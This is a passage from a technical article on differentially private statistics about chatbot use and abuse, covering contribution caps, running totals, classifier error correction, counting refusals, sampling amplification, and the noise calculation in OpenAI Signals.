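Suppose one more account makes 5,000 attempts at the common jailbreak, each in a new conversation. The true total is now 25,000.

| Cap | Total after capping | Cases left out | 95% noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,001 | 4,999 | ±3 |
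| 20 | 20,020 | 4,980 | ±60 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 4,000 | ±3,000 |
| 5,000 | 25,000 | 0 | ±15,000 |

With a cap of 20, the noise is much smaller than the 4,980 attempts the cap leaves out. If the same account made 50,000 attempts the next month, the published total would not reflect the increase. A cap of 5,000 would count all of the first month's attempts, but would add noise of ±15,000.

Better noise would not solve this problem, because differential privacy has to hide any single account, even one responsible for a fifth of all cases. *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* (2023) proves more generally that no method for estimating averages can combine strong privacy with high accuracy and very low bias. In the standard method, the noise averages out to zero, and only the capping introduces bias.

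Ordinary chatbot use is also very uneven. Gupta and colleagues found that in WildChat, 2% of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Fiction made up 34% of all English conversations, but only 7.1% when they counted one conversation per user. For ordinary use, the lower figure is often more useful because it better reflects how many people ask for fiction.

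The heaviest users often matter most in abuse counts. An account with 5,000 attempts may be searching systematically for a prompt that works. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It reported over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 each. A release that capped each account at 20 exchanges would have counted at most 480,000 of them, or 3%. One campaign generated 3.4 million exchanges from hundreds of accounts, and the same cap would have reduced its count to fewer than 20,000.

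*Form Without Function* (2026) found a similar concentration on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Ten accounts had posted 141,258 of the items the study classed as toxic, manipulative or malicious, or 20.5% of the total. With a cap of 20 per account, they would have added 200 to the count.

A cap can also fail in the opposite way, by letting one operator with many accounts add too many cases. Anthropic describes one proxy network, a service that resells access to AI models, that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Even with a cap of 1, such a network could add as many cases as all other users of the common jailbreak combined.

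The developer can recover some of the lost information by publishing how many accounts made 1 attempt, 2 to 19, 20 to 999, and 1,000 or more. Each account falls in exactly one band, so a noise scale of 1 is enough for all four counts at ε = 1. If 300 accounts each made over 1,000 attempts, the top band would show about 300. The noise would still hide a single such account, as the guarantee requires, so a regulator who needs to know about it would have to receive an exact report in confidence.

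The choice of cap can itself leak private information, because a cap set at the largest number of attempts in the data would reveal that number. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), a method for measuring online advertising, spends part of the privacy budget on a noisy estimate of how much users typically contribute and uses it to set each day's cap. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) gives a method for choosing a cap for a fixed list of categories that comes within a factor of two of the best choice. Wikimedia tuned its settings on the real data. Adeleye and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy guarantee does not cover this step, and they kept the detailed test results confidential.

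A cap also requires the developer to know which conversations came from the same user. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that this conflicts with data minimisation, the principle of storing as little personal data as possible, because without a cap the curator could delete the identifiers. Wikimedia avoided the conflict by having users' devices do the counting. For a chatbot that saves each user's history, the cap adds little to what the company already stores.

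### Twelve releases a year

If each monthly release uses ε = 1, an account that appears in all twelve has a guarantee of only ε = 12 for the year. Wikimedia accepts a similar weakness because its privacy budget resets every day. Adeleye and colleagues write that someone who repeatedly visits the same page from the same country over a long period could become visible in the data.

To keep the whole year within ε = 1, the developer can give each month one twelfth of the budget. At a cap of 1, the noise scale rises to 12 and the error to about ±36. That error is still below 0.2% of the common jailbreak's count, but the rare type's published count could be anywhere from 4 to 76.

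The developer can avoid this loss by counting each account only once a year, in the first month the classifier flags it. Each account then affects only one of the twelve counts, so every month can use ε = 1 with an error of ±3. However, the series now counts only accounts newly flagged that year, so it will tend to fall during the year even if abuse stays constant. The developer also has to keep a record of which accounts it has already counted until December.

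Running totals, such as the number of accounts flagged so far this year, need more care. A case from January is part of all twelve totals. If the developer adds fresh noise to each total, it needs a scale of 12 even when every account counts only once a year. The standard remedy is the binary tree mechanism, which reuses noisy subtotals:

1. Divide the year into single months, pairs of months, blocks of four and one block of eight (January to August).
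2. Add noise once to the count for each block. A case falls into at most four blocks, so a scale of 4 is enough at ε = 1.
3. Build each running total from as few blocks as possible. The total for July is the sum of January–April, May–June and July.

Each total in the year combines at most three blocks, so its error is at most about ±20, compared with ±36 when noise is added to each total separately.

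For a series this short, adding up the twelve noisy monthly counts is better still, with an error of about ±10 in December. The tree becomes useful when there are many more updates. If the developer updated the total every hour for a year, adding up the noisy hourly counts would give an error of about ±260, while the tree's error would stay below about ±140. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves that no other method can make the largest error grow more slowly as the series gets longer. For pure ε-differential privacy, that error grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of updates.

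They assume that each person takes part in at most one event, which is often untrue of abuse. An account that the classifier flags in all twelve months adds 12 to the single months, 12 to the pairs, 12 to the blocks of four and 8 to the block of eight. The noise scale would therefore have to rise from 4 to 44, and a total built from three blocks would have an error of about ±220. Splitting the budget over the months and adding up the monthly counts would give an error of about ±115 by December. The tree therefore best suits counts of first offences. *Matrix Factorization for Practical Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) develops correlated noise for users who contribute repeatedly, though for running averages rather than totals.

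### Correcting the classifier

The counts so far assume a perfect classifier. Suppose instead that it finds 90% of the common jailbreaks (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.01% of all other conversations (its false-positive rate). It would flag 18,000 real cases and about 50,000 other conversations. The release would report about 68,000 ± 3 when the true number is 20,000.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with the same problem when it estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. The paper shows that for rare violations the false-positive rate matters far more than recall. False positives can multiply the count, whereas poor recall can at worst reduce it to zero.

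If the developer knows the recall r and the false-positive rate f, it can correct the measured share of flagged conversations with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f).

The corrected share here is (0.0136% − 0.01%) / (90% − 0.01%), or about 0.004%, which is 20,000 of the 500 million conversations. Pinterest applies the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share, and in this example it is almost three quarters of that share.

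In practice, the developer has to estimate both rates from a sample of hand-labelled conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error that includes the uncertainty from this sample. For rare events, the margin can be larger than the count itself. Suppose reviewers read 100,000 innocent conversations and find that the classifier flagged 10 of them. Even if this estimate of f is exactly right, the corrected count is 20,000 ± 34,000. Reviewers would have to read about 30 million conversations to reduce the margin to ±2,000.

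Checking conversations that the classifier has flagged is much more efficient. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 68,000 flagged conversations and find 265 real jailbreaks, the developer can estimate that about 18,000 of the flagged conversations are real jailbreaks. Dividing by the classifier's recall of 90% gives an estimated total of 20,000 ± 2,100 jailbreaks. The reviewers have to repeat this every month, because the share of flagged conversations that are real jailbreaks changes whenever jailbreaks become more or less common, even if the classifier stays the same.

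The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the recall, which is hard to measure. The 2,000 missed cases are spread among almost 500 million unflagged conversations, or about one in 250,000. Pinterest handles rare violations by sampling items with high risk scores more often, then weighting the results to correct for this. This made violations 6 to 11 times as common in its samples. With the same improvement, a developer would still have to read thousands of conversations to find each missed jailbreak.

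For the rare type, a classifier with these error rates would find 36 real cases among 50,000 false ones. A sample of 1,000 flagged cases would probably contain one real case or none. To get a usable number, reviewers would have to check everything the classifier flagged, perhaps after a stricter second classifier had narrowed it down. The false-positive rate would have to be below one in 12 million to keep false cases from outnumbering real ones. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) encountered a milder form of this problem with 2,977 police incident logs. The margins of error for the rarer categories were still wide after a correction based on human review.

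Labelling by hand creates two privacy problems. Reviewers have to read private conversations, which differential privacy does not prevent. Each conversation they read also has far more influence on the published number. In the sample of 1,000, each real jailbreak represents 68 flagged conversations, or about 76 cases after correcting for recall. One account can therefore change the result by about 76 instead of 1, and at ε = 1 the noise has to grow to about ±230. That is still small compared with the sampling margin of ±2,100. If the developer relied on the 100,000 innocent conversations instead, one label could change the result by more than 5,000, and the noise would be about ±17,000. In either case, the developer can't publish the reviewers' exact tallies.

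### Refusals

Refusals are much more common than jailbreaks. If the model refuses at least one request in 2% of conversations, that is 10 million conversations a month. Even with a cap of 20 per account and only 0.05 of the privacy budget, the error is ±1,200, or about 0.01%. The average account has ten conversations a month, so a cap of 20 should affect few accounts apart from automated ones.

The total is hard to interpret, however, because a refusal can be right or wrong.

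| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Correct refusal | Failed safeguard |
| Harmless request | Wrongful refusal | Normal use |

If refusals fall from 10 million to 8 million, the model may have stopped turning away harmless questions about medicines, or it may have started to help with malware. To tell these apart, the developer needs one label for whether the model refused and another for whether the request was harmful. Refusals are usually easy to label, but harm can be difficult even for people to judge, since a question about the lethal dose of a painkiller may come from a worried parent or from someone planning to take it.

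Suppose that 8 million of the refusals are correct and 2 million are wrongful. A classifier that labels 90% of each group correctly would produce a count of 2.6 million wrongful refusals, which is 30% too high. Because wrongful refusals are common, a modest sample is enough to correct the count. If reviewers check 2,000 refusals and judge 20% of them wrongful, the estimate is 2 million ± 175,000.

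That margin assumes the reviewers are always right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that when they are wrong, the classifier's measured error rates describe how often it agrees with them, not how often it is correct. The developer can adjust for this only if it knows the reviewers' error rates. If they wrongly object to 5% of the correct refusals, they add 400,000 to the estimate, more than twice the margin of error from the sample.

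## What random sampling adds to privacy and costs in accuracy

People can review only a small sample of conversations, and a developer may want its classifier to label only a sample as well. If the developer picks the sample at random and keeps secret which conversations it picked, every user gains some privacy, because outsiders can't tell whether that user's conversations contributed to the result. Researchers call this gain amplification by sampling. Steinke traces its first explicit statement to a 2009 blog post by the computer scientist Adam Smith. Amplification lets the developer add less noise to the sample's count, but the resulting estimate is still less accurate than a noisy count of the full logs.

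### The theorem and its proof

Let M be an (ε, δ)-differentially private procedure, such as a count with Laplace noise. The developer puts each account into a sample independently with probability q, the sampling rate, and runs M on the sample alone. The published result is then (ε′, δ′)-differentially private for all accounts, with

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ.

At a sampling rate of 1%, ε = 1 becomes about 0.017 and ε = 5 becomes about 0.91. When ε is small, sampling roughly multiplies it by the sampling rate q, so a 1% sample makes it almost 100 times smaller. When ε is large, a 1% sample only subtracts about ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so ε = 10 becomes 5.4.

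The proof compares what happens when a person enters the sample with what happens when she doesn't. Let D contain Maria's data and let D′ be the same data without her. Let T be the random sample of everyone else, and let a be the probability that M(T) gives a result in some set S. Without Maria, the probability of a result in S is simply a. With Maria, there are two cases:

1. With probability 1 − q, she stays out of the sample. M runs on T, so the probability is again a.
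2. With probability q, she enters the sample. M runs on T plus Maria's data, which is a neighbour of T, so the probability is at most e^ε × a + δ.

Accounts enter the sample independently, so T has the same distribution in both cases. Averaging over the two cases gives at most

(1 − q)a + q(e^ε × a + δ) = (1 + q(e^ε − 1))a + qδ,

which is the bound in the theorem. The definition also requires the reverse bound, on how much more likely a result can be without Maria than with her. For δ = 0, the two cases give a probability of at least (1 − q + qe^(−ε))a with Maria. Multiplying 1 − q + qe^(−ε) by 1 − q + qe^ε never gives less than 1, so a is at most 1 − q + qe^ε times the probability with Maria. That factor is e^ε′ again. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) works out this direction for positive δ too, and finds that it needs an even smaller δ than qδ.

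*Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) proves that no better formula holds for every procedure M. To see why, suppose that only Maria has a flagged conversation, and that M reports whether the sample contains a flagged account, correctly with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Without Maria, M outputs "yes" with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). With her, the probability is (1 − q + qe^ε)/(e^ε + 1), which is higher by exactly the factor in the theorem.

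Independent draws produce a sample whose size varies, so survey agencies with fixed budgets often prefer to draw exactly m people out of n. Balle and colleagues prove the same formula for these fixed-size samples, with q = m/n, but for a version of differential privacy in which neighbouring data sets have the same size and differ in one person's record. A chatbot developer has little reason to fix the size, because an independent 1% sample of 50 million accounts will nearly always contain between 498,000 and 502,000 of them.

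### The cost in accuracy

Suppose that the developer of the invented chatbot service samples 1% of accounts and wants a final ε of 1. Solving the formula for the ε of the procedure that runs on the sample gives

ε = ln(1 + (e − 1)/0.01) ≈ 5.15.

The noise added to the sample's count therefore needs a scale of only 1/5.15, or about 0.19. But the developer must multiply that noisy count by 100 to estimate the total, which also multiplies the noise by 100. The standard deviation of the noise in the published number is about 27, compared with 1.4 if the developer had counted all accounts.

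Sampling also introduces error because the sample may happen to contain too many or too few of the relevant accounts. If N accounts have one case each, the standard deviation of this error is √(N(1 − q)/q). At a sampling rate of q = 1%, that is about 1,400 for the 20,000 cases of the common jailbreak and about 63 for the 40 cases of the rare one. The sample would contain none of those 40 cases in about two months out of three.

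The table shows the same calculation for other sampling rates, always with a final ε of 1. The errors are standard deviations.

| Sampling rate | ε on the sample | Privacy noise | Sampling error on 20,000 | Sampling error on 40 | Conversations to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 500 million |
| 50% | 1.49 | 1.9 | 141 | 6 | 250 million |
| 10% | 2.90 | 4.9 | 424 | 19 | 50 million |
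| 1% | 5.15 | 27 | 1,407 | 63 | 5 million |
| 0.1% | 7.45 | 190 | 4,470 | 200 | 500,000 |

At a 1% sampling rate, the common jailbreak's count has a 95% margin of about ±2,800, or 14%. This is precise enough to detect a doubling in jailbreaks but not a rise of a few per cent. Refusals are common enough for sampling to work well. If each of the 10 million refusals came from a different account, the sampling error would be about 0.3%.

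For a single count, no sampling rate can beat the full count at the same final ε. After scaling up, the noise on a sampled count has a scale of 1/(qε), whereas the full count needs only 1/ε′. The logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

ε′ = ln((1 − q) × 1 + q × e^ε) ≥ (1 − q) × ln 1 + q × ln e^ε = qε.

Since ε′ is at least qε, the noise scale 1/(qε) is at least as large as 1/ε′. The two are equal only if q = 1, and any lower sampling rate also adds sampling error. The same proof works for a table of many counts, because a higher sensitivity multiplies both noise scales equally.

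The approximation ε′ ≈ qε can overstate the benefit of sampling. *Controlling Privacy Loss in Sampling Schemes* (Bun, Drechsler and colleagues, 2022) uses it in an example to conclude that, with a secret 1% sample and a final ε of 1, an analyst can make the noise on the sample's result 100 times smaller. The approximation fails at that point, and the exact formula allows only about 5 times less noise. With 100 times less, the procedure on the sample would have ε = 100, and the final guarantee would be about ε = 95. The paper's theorems do not depend on this example.

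Experiments with other statistics found similar results. Miranda-Pascual, Parra-Arnau and Strufe (2026), in *The Adverse Effects of Omitting Records in Differential Privacy*, computed averages, most common values and clusters with and without sampling, at four values of ε and 99 sampling rates. At the same level of privacy, sampling made the results worse for every method at almost every rate. The researchers attribute the few exceptions to rounding in computer arithmetic or chance.

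The loss of accuracy depended on the question. Averages stayed within 2% of the truth even at low sampling rates. But when the question was which age was most common among 32,561 adults, sampling raised the chance of a wrong answer from under 18% to over 60% for most of the sampling rates tested. A developer reporting the most common type of jailbreak could have the same problem if several types are about equally frequent.

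### What sampling saves

Sampling mainly saves labelling work. With a 1% sample, the classifier processes 5 million conversations a month instead of 500 million, which matters if the classifier is itself a large language model. Fewer conversations also pass through the analysis system and reach human reviewers. Anthropic, for example, uses samples of conversations to study how people use Claude. But if a developer already runs its classifier on every conversation to block abuse, it has all the labels it needs, and sampling them would only make the count less accurate.

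A developer that samples to save money can still use amplification to reduce the noise. If it ignored amplification and used ε = 1 on the sample, the scaled-up noise would have a standard deviation of 141 instead of 27. The total error would rise only from 1,407 to 1,414 for the common jailbreak, but from 69 to 155 for the rare one.

Amplification also reduces the noise needed when people check the classifier's work. Reviewing 1,000 of the 68,000 flagged conversations required privacy noise of about ±230 at ε = 1. If the developer picks each flagged conversation independently with a probability of 1 in 68 and keeps secret which ones it picked, noise of about ±48 is enough. The sampling margin is still far larger than either figure.

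According to Steinke, amplification is most often used in training machine learning models. Training takes many steps, each on a small fresh sample, because running every step on the full data would take far too much computation. He shows that tracking the whole distribution of privacy loss gives a better bound on the total over many steps than applying the amplification theorem to each step and combining the ε values. Miranda-Pascual and colleagues cite earlier research finding that, even in training, larger samples give more accuracy for the same privacy.

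### Keeping the sample secret

Maria benefits from amplification only if others don't know whether she is in the sample. They can know who else is in it, because the proof works for each possible T separately. But if they learn that Maria was in the sample, only case 2 of the proof applies, and her guarantee weakens from ε′ to ε.

People could easily learn who was in the sample if the developer also uses it to enforce its rules. Suppose reviewers read the flagged conversations in the 1% sample and ban the worst offenders. Anyone who hears that the developer has banned Maria then knows that she was in the sample. The ban itself also reveals that she broke the rules, and differential privacy doesn't hide that. But a message telling her that a reviewer had read her conversations and found nothing wrong would also reveal that she was in the sample.

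The loss of privacy is large because the developer used amplification to justify adding less noise. At ε = 1, the count could raise a manager's suspicion of Maria from 50% to 73% at most. If the manager knows that she was in the sample, the relevant ε is 5.15, and the suspicion could rise to 99.4%.

Several precautions can help:

- The developer can draw one sample for statistics and another for enforcement, so that a ban or a review notice says nothing about who was in the statistical sample.
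- It should choose accounts with secret random numbers. A rule such as "all account numbers ending in 00" also selects about 1% of accounts, but anyone who knows Maria's number can check whether she is among them.
- If it can't keep the sample secret, it can calculate the noise as if there were no amplification. As the figures above show, this costs almost nothing for a common type of abuse.

The developer should also draw a new sample every month. With fresh samples, twelve releases at a final ε of 1 add up to ε = 12, as they would without sampling. If the developer keeps the same 1% of accounts all year, it has to add up the monthly ε values on the sample first, which gives 12 × 5.15 ≈ 62. It can then apply the theorem only once, which lowers the year's total to only about ε = 57. A fixed panel makes it easier to see how the same people's behaviour changes, but it needs much more noise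 for the same guarantee.

### Sampling accounts or conversations

So far the developer has sampled whole accounts, including all of their conversations. Sampling individual conversations seems simpler and exposes less of each user's history, but it gives heavy users little protection. With 100 conversations and a sampling rate of 1%, the chance that at least one enters the sample is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

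The proof still works if "Maria enters the sample" means that at least one of her conversations does, but q then rises from 1% to 63%. The next table shows the effect when the developer uses ε = 5.15 on the sample and counts each account at most once. The guarantee has to cover the worst case, so the table allows for accounts whose conversations are all jailbreak attempts.

| Conversations in the month | Chance that at least one enters the sample | Final ε for the account |
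|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 5.15 |

Even an average user, with ten conversations a month, would have a much weaker guarantee than the ε = 1 the developer intended. The estimate would also be wrong, because an account with 100 attempts would appear in the sample 63% of the time, and after multiplying by 100 it would count as 63 accounts on average.

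Sampling accounts avoids both problems but can increase the sampling error in a count of attempts. Suppose 1,000 accounts make 20 jailbreak attempts each, for a total of 20,000. A 1% sample of conversations estimates this total with a standard deviation of about 1,400. A 1% sample of accounts contains only about ten of the 1,000, which raises the standard deviation to about 6,300. A lower contribution cap reduces this error.

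### Oversampling flagged conversations

A plain 1% sample is inefficient for studying abuse because its 5 million conversations would include only about 200 cases of the common jailbreak. The developer may want to sample suspicious accounts more often, much as Pinterest does with content that has a high risk score. A person's chance of inclusion would then depend on their data.

The effect on privacy depends on how the developer sets the rates. Suppose a cheap filter examines each account separately, and the developer samples 50% of the accounts it flags and 1% of the others. If the developer chose these rates in advance, accounts still enter the sample independently, and the theorem applies to each group with its own rate. In an earlier working paper, *Controlling Privacy Loss in Survey Sampling* (2020), Bun and colleagues call this a stratified guarantee, because survey statisticians call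 such groups strata. With ε = 5.15 on the sample, the final ε is 1 for an unflagged account and 4.5 for a flagged one, so the users with the most to hide get the weakest protection. To state a single ε for everyone, the developer has to calculate it from the highest sampling rate, as Miranda-Pascual and colleagues point out.

Privacy can suffer much worse when one person's data can change how the developer samples other people. Suppose that the developer adds 1,000 accounts to the sample whenever the filter flags more than 20,000. If Maria's account is the 20,001st flagged, her data increase the sample by 1,000. A noisy count of the sample's size that would normally have a guarantee of ε now has a guarantee of only 1,000ε. Bun and colleagues use this argument to show that data-dependent sampling can leave people with less privacy than no sampling. Miranda-Pascual and colleagues found a more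 extreme case, in which a rule always deletes the most unusual records. In the worst case such a rule gives no guarantee at all, because one new record can change which of the others count as unusual.

Even rounding the sample size can weaken privacy. In proportional sampling, a common survey method, the statistician draws the same share of people from every stratum. Bun and colleagues give the example of a 10% sample from a stratum of 14 people, where the target of 1.4 people rounds to 1. If one more person joins the stratum, the target becomes 1.5, which rounds to 2, so a single person has changed the sample size. According to the working paper, the change can be as large as the number of strata if one person affects the rounding in all of them.

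Bun and colleagues solve this by rounding at random, so that 1.4 becomes 2 with probability 40% and 1 otherwise. They prove that the final guarantee is then at most

ε′ = ln(1 + 2q(e^(2ε) − 1)) + ln(1 + q(e^(2ε) − 1)),

provided that every stratum is large enough to supply at least one person on average. For small ε, this is about 6qε. At a sampling rate of 1%, ε = 1 becomes at most 0.18, which is still a large gain but about ten times the 0.017 for independent sampling. They expect that a closer analysis could reduce the factor of 6. A developer can avoid the issue altogether by drawing accounts independently within each stratum.

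More refined survey designs are harder to protect. Neyman allocation minimises the sampling error of an average by drawing more people from large strata and from strata where the quantity of interest varies most. A chatbot developer using it would sample more heavily from the types of conversation where abuse rates vary most between users. Bun and colleagues tested this method on simulated data for US businesses, divided into 12 strata by number of employees, with a total sample of 10,000. Changing the data for one business increased the number sampled from the stratum of the largest businesses from 225 to 244. This might hardly affect an average, but a noisy count of the sampled businesses in each stratum would reveal far more than its ε implies.

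### Sampling whole groups

A developer might also use cluster sampling, which selects whole groups of users at random. For example, it could pick 1% of its corporate customers at random and analyse all conversations by their employees. Each employee has a 1% chance of entering the sample, as with independent sampling, but the privacy gain almost disappears.

The published result can show which groups the developer picked. Suppose the developer randomly picks one of two firms and publishes a noisy count of its flagged users. One firm has no flagged users and the other has 500. If the published number is close to zero, readers can tell that the first firm was picked, so uncertainty about the sample no longer protects its employees. If one of them had a flagged conversation, only the noise would hide it.

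Bun and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for cluster sampling that coincide when all clusters have the same size. If a cluster has n people and the developer picks a share q of the clusters, the guarantee in the worst case is

ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1) × q/(q + (1 − q)e^(−2nε))).

As n grows, e^(−2nε) quickly approaches zero, and ε′ approaches ε. With q = 1% and ε = 1, the formula gives ε′ = 0.48 for clusters of two people, 0.87 for three and 0.997 for five. A firm with 40 employees would therefore get almost no privacy amplification.

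A published count can reveal which cluster the developer picked even when the clusters have similar members. The 2020 working paper shows this with two clusters of equal size, in which each person has a 50% chance of having some attribute. The two totals still differ by chance, and in large clusters this difference is much bigger than the privacy noise. Analysing all conversations from one randomly chosen day has the same weakness if the number of jailbreaks varies from day to day. The developer can recover some privacy by sampling people at random within the chosen clusters. If it includes each person with probability r, the final privacy parameter is at most about rε when ε is small.

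Sampling accounts doesn't cause this problem, even though it also selects conversations in groups. The guarantee covers the whole account, and the noise is large enough to hide everything the account can add under the cap.

### Publishing a sample without noise

A developer still needs to add noise to its statistics, even though sampling already makes the result random. Suppose it publishes exact counts from a 1% sample, multiplied by 100, for every country and type of jailbreak. A cell that shows 100 stands for one sampled account. If Maria is the only person in her country who tried a certain type of jailbreak, that cell has a 1% chance of showing 100, whereas without her data it would always show 0.

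No value of ε can account for a result that is impossible without Maria's data, so δ has to be at least 1%. That is 10,000 times the 10⁻⁶ that Steinke suggests, and it would even allow the developer to publish the complete conversations of the roughly 500,000 accounts in the sample. Miranda-Pascual and colleagues note that dropping records is ε-differentially private by itself only if all of them are dropped.

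Sampling partly hides individuals in a large count. The sample would contain about 200 of the 20,000 accounts that tried the common jailbreak, and this number varies by about 14 between random draws, while Maria can change it by at most 1. But differential privacy has to hold for every possible data set, including one in which Maria is the only case. It also has to hold against someone who knows which other accounts are in the sample. That person could subtract them from the exact count and tell whether Maria was included.

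### No protection from the curator

Amplification limits what readers can learn from the published figures. Like the noise, it does not protect against the developer's own staff or a hacker, because the developer knows who is in the sample and still stores the other 99% of the conversations. Sampling reduces these risks only if it changes what the developer stores or who can read it, for example if analysts can read the sample but not the full logs.

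## OpenAI Signals and its noisy usage statistics

OpenAI combines random sampling with noise in OpenAI Signals, its public data on how people use ChatGPT. The company launched Signals in February 2026 and released version 3.0 on 26 October. The data show what share of messages concern writing, programming or other topics, and how these shares differ by age group, country and subscription plan, but include no figures on misuse. At launch, OpenAI (2026) presented Signals as evidence about AI and work for policymakers, educators and researchers.

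Signals grew out of *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper that Aaron Chatterji and colleagues published in 2025 through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* called the paper the largest study of consumer ChatGPT use to date. Signals reuses the paper's classifier instructions but samples messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight. Chatterji and colleagues instead picked conversations at random and then took one message from each.

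### From messages to tables

OpenAI described its method in February in OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, which survives in a copy. Together with the data dictionary, a file called README, it gives these steps:

1. OpenAI draws 100,000 messages at random from each month's consumer messages.
2. A language model removes personal details from the text, and the system separates each message from the user's account.
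3. A classifier, GPT-5 mini, labels the message by topic, by whether it relates to work, and by whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task or expressing something. It also sees up to ten earlier messages from the conversation.
4. A program counts the labels, adds noise and converts the noisy counts into shares.
5. OpenAI leaves out groups that are too small.

No person reads the messages. OpenAI checked the classifier by comparing its labels with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs shared with users' consent. The error rates on real ChatGPT messages could therefore be different.

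Version 3.0 samples 1,000,000 messages a month and omits cells with 100 or fewer weighted requests, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026), an article in the trade publication PPC Land. If OpenAI applies this threshold to the exact counts rather than the noisy ones, the statistics are open to the same attack as Wikipedia's page views.

### How much noise OpenAI adds

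The README for version 1.0 gives the full calculation. OpenAI promises (ε, δ)-differential privacy for each message across all tables combined, with ε = 2 and δ = 1/N, where N is the number of messages sent in the period. For version 3.0, Rijo reports ε = 1 for July to September 2026 and a larger value for earlier months, but does not report δ or the privacy unit. The calculations below therefore use version 1.0.

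OpenAI uses Gaussian noise, which depends on how much one message can change all the tables taken together. The release has 24 tables, but no message comes from both India and the United States, so one message can appear in at most 21 of them. In each table it affects one cell. OpenAI also weights the messages so that every day of the month has its correct share, and no weight exceeds 1.5. For Gaussian noise, the relevant sensitivity is the square root of the summed squares of these changes:

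Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87.

The stated guarantee does count amplification by sampling. If OpenAI samples a share s of all messages, it calculates the noise from

ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s) and δ′ = δ/s,

which is the amplification theorem solved for the procedure that runs on the sample. The README does not give s or N. Suppose that OpenAI draws its 100,000 messages from 10 billion. The procedure on the sample can then use ε′ ≈ 13.4 and δ′ = 1/100,000, and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 2.7 messages. Without amplification it would be about 21.

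Sampling error is much larger than the privacy noise. Writing made up 34.1% of requests in July 2024, and in a random sample of 100,000 messages, the number about writing typically varies by about 150, or 0.15 percentage points. The privacy noise changes the published share by a few thousandths of a percentage point, far less than the tenth of a point to which OpenAI rounds its shares.

Because there is so little noise, most of the protection comes from keeping the sample secret. If an attacker knew every other message in the sample and knew that a certain message might be in it, only the noise would protect that message, and the attacker could correctly guess whether it was there up to about 90% of the time. The attacker would need that much knowledge to succeed, and OpenAI has not published which messages it drew.

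The value of δ is somewhat high, since it should be far smaller than one divided by the number of protected records. In practice the risk is small, because with Gaussian noise the ε bound fails only at rare, extreme noise values, and usually by a small margin. Even so, OpenAI could have used a smaller δ with little loss of accuracy.

The calculation also assumes that a message affects only its own label. But the classifier reads up to ten earlier messages as context, so one message can change the labels of up to ten later messages. The exact guarantee for a message is therefore weaker than ε = 2, although few messages will change many labels.

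### One message or one person

OpenAI has described the protected unit as both an individual and a message. It promised on its February methodology page that "the presence or absence of any single individual" would not meaningfully change the results, and in its launch report that it would not expose any individual's activity. But the README guarantees only "message-level privacy", and its noise calculation covers only the addition or removal of one message.

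The difference matters for anyone who sends many messages. Adding up the ε for each message gives a user with 300 messages a total of ε = 600, but this greatly overstates the risk because OpenAI samples so few messages. If it samples 1 in 100,000, there is a 99.7% chance that none of the user's 300 messages is included.

The proof of the amplification theorem gives a better bound. For a user with k messages, the chance that exactly one enters the sample is about ks. In that case the procedure on the sample can make a result at most e^ε′ times as likely, apart from δ′. Averaging this with the much more likely case in which no message enters gives

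ε for the user ≈ ln(1 + k(e^ε − 1)).

The formula doesn't cover the rare case in which two or more messages enter the sample, so the user's δ has to include the probability of that case.

| Messages in the month | Chance that any enters the sample | ε by simple addition | ε with the better bound | Chance that two or more enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 2 | 2.0 | none |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20 | 4.2 | 1 in 220 million |
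| 100 | 0.1% | 200 | 6.5 | 1 in 2 million |
| 300 | 0.3% | 600 | 7.6 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 8.8 | 1 in 20,000 |

For the user with 300 messages, ε = 7.6 allows some results to be about 1,900 times as likely with that person's data as without it. In the worst case, Maria's manager could go from 50% to 99.95% certainty. This would hardly ever happen with a worldwide table, because the manager would have to know almost everyone else's data and one of Maria's messages would have to be in the sample. But the protection comes from the low sampling rate, so it would weaken if OpenAI sampled a much larger share of messages without adding more noise.

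OpenAI could have protected whole users by sampling accounts and capping how many messages each one contributes, but this would have required knowing which messages came from the same account. Separating messages from accounts before labelling them makes this harder, but it also limits what is exposed about each user to the people and programs handling the labels.

### New quarters and restated months

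OpenAI promised quarterly updates at launch, but the version 1.0 README has no rule for adding up the privacy losses of successive releases. A message sent in August 2026 appears only in tables that cover that month, so adding messages from later months does not by itself affect that message's ε.

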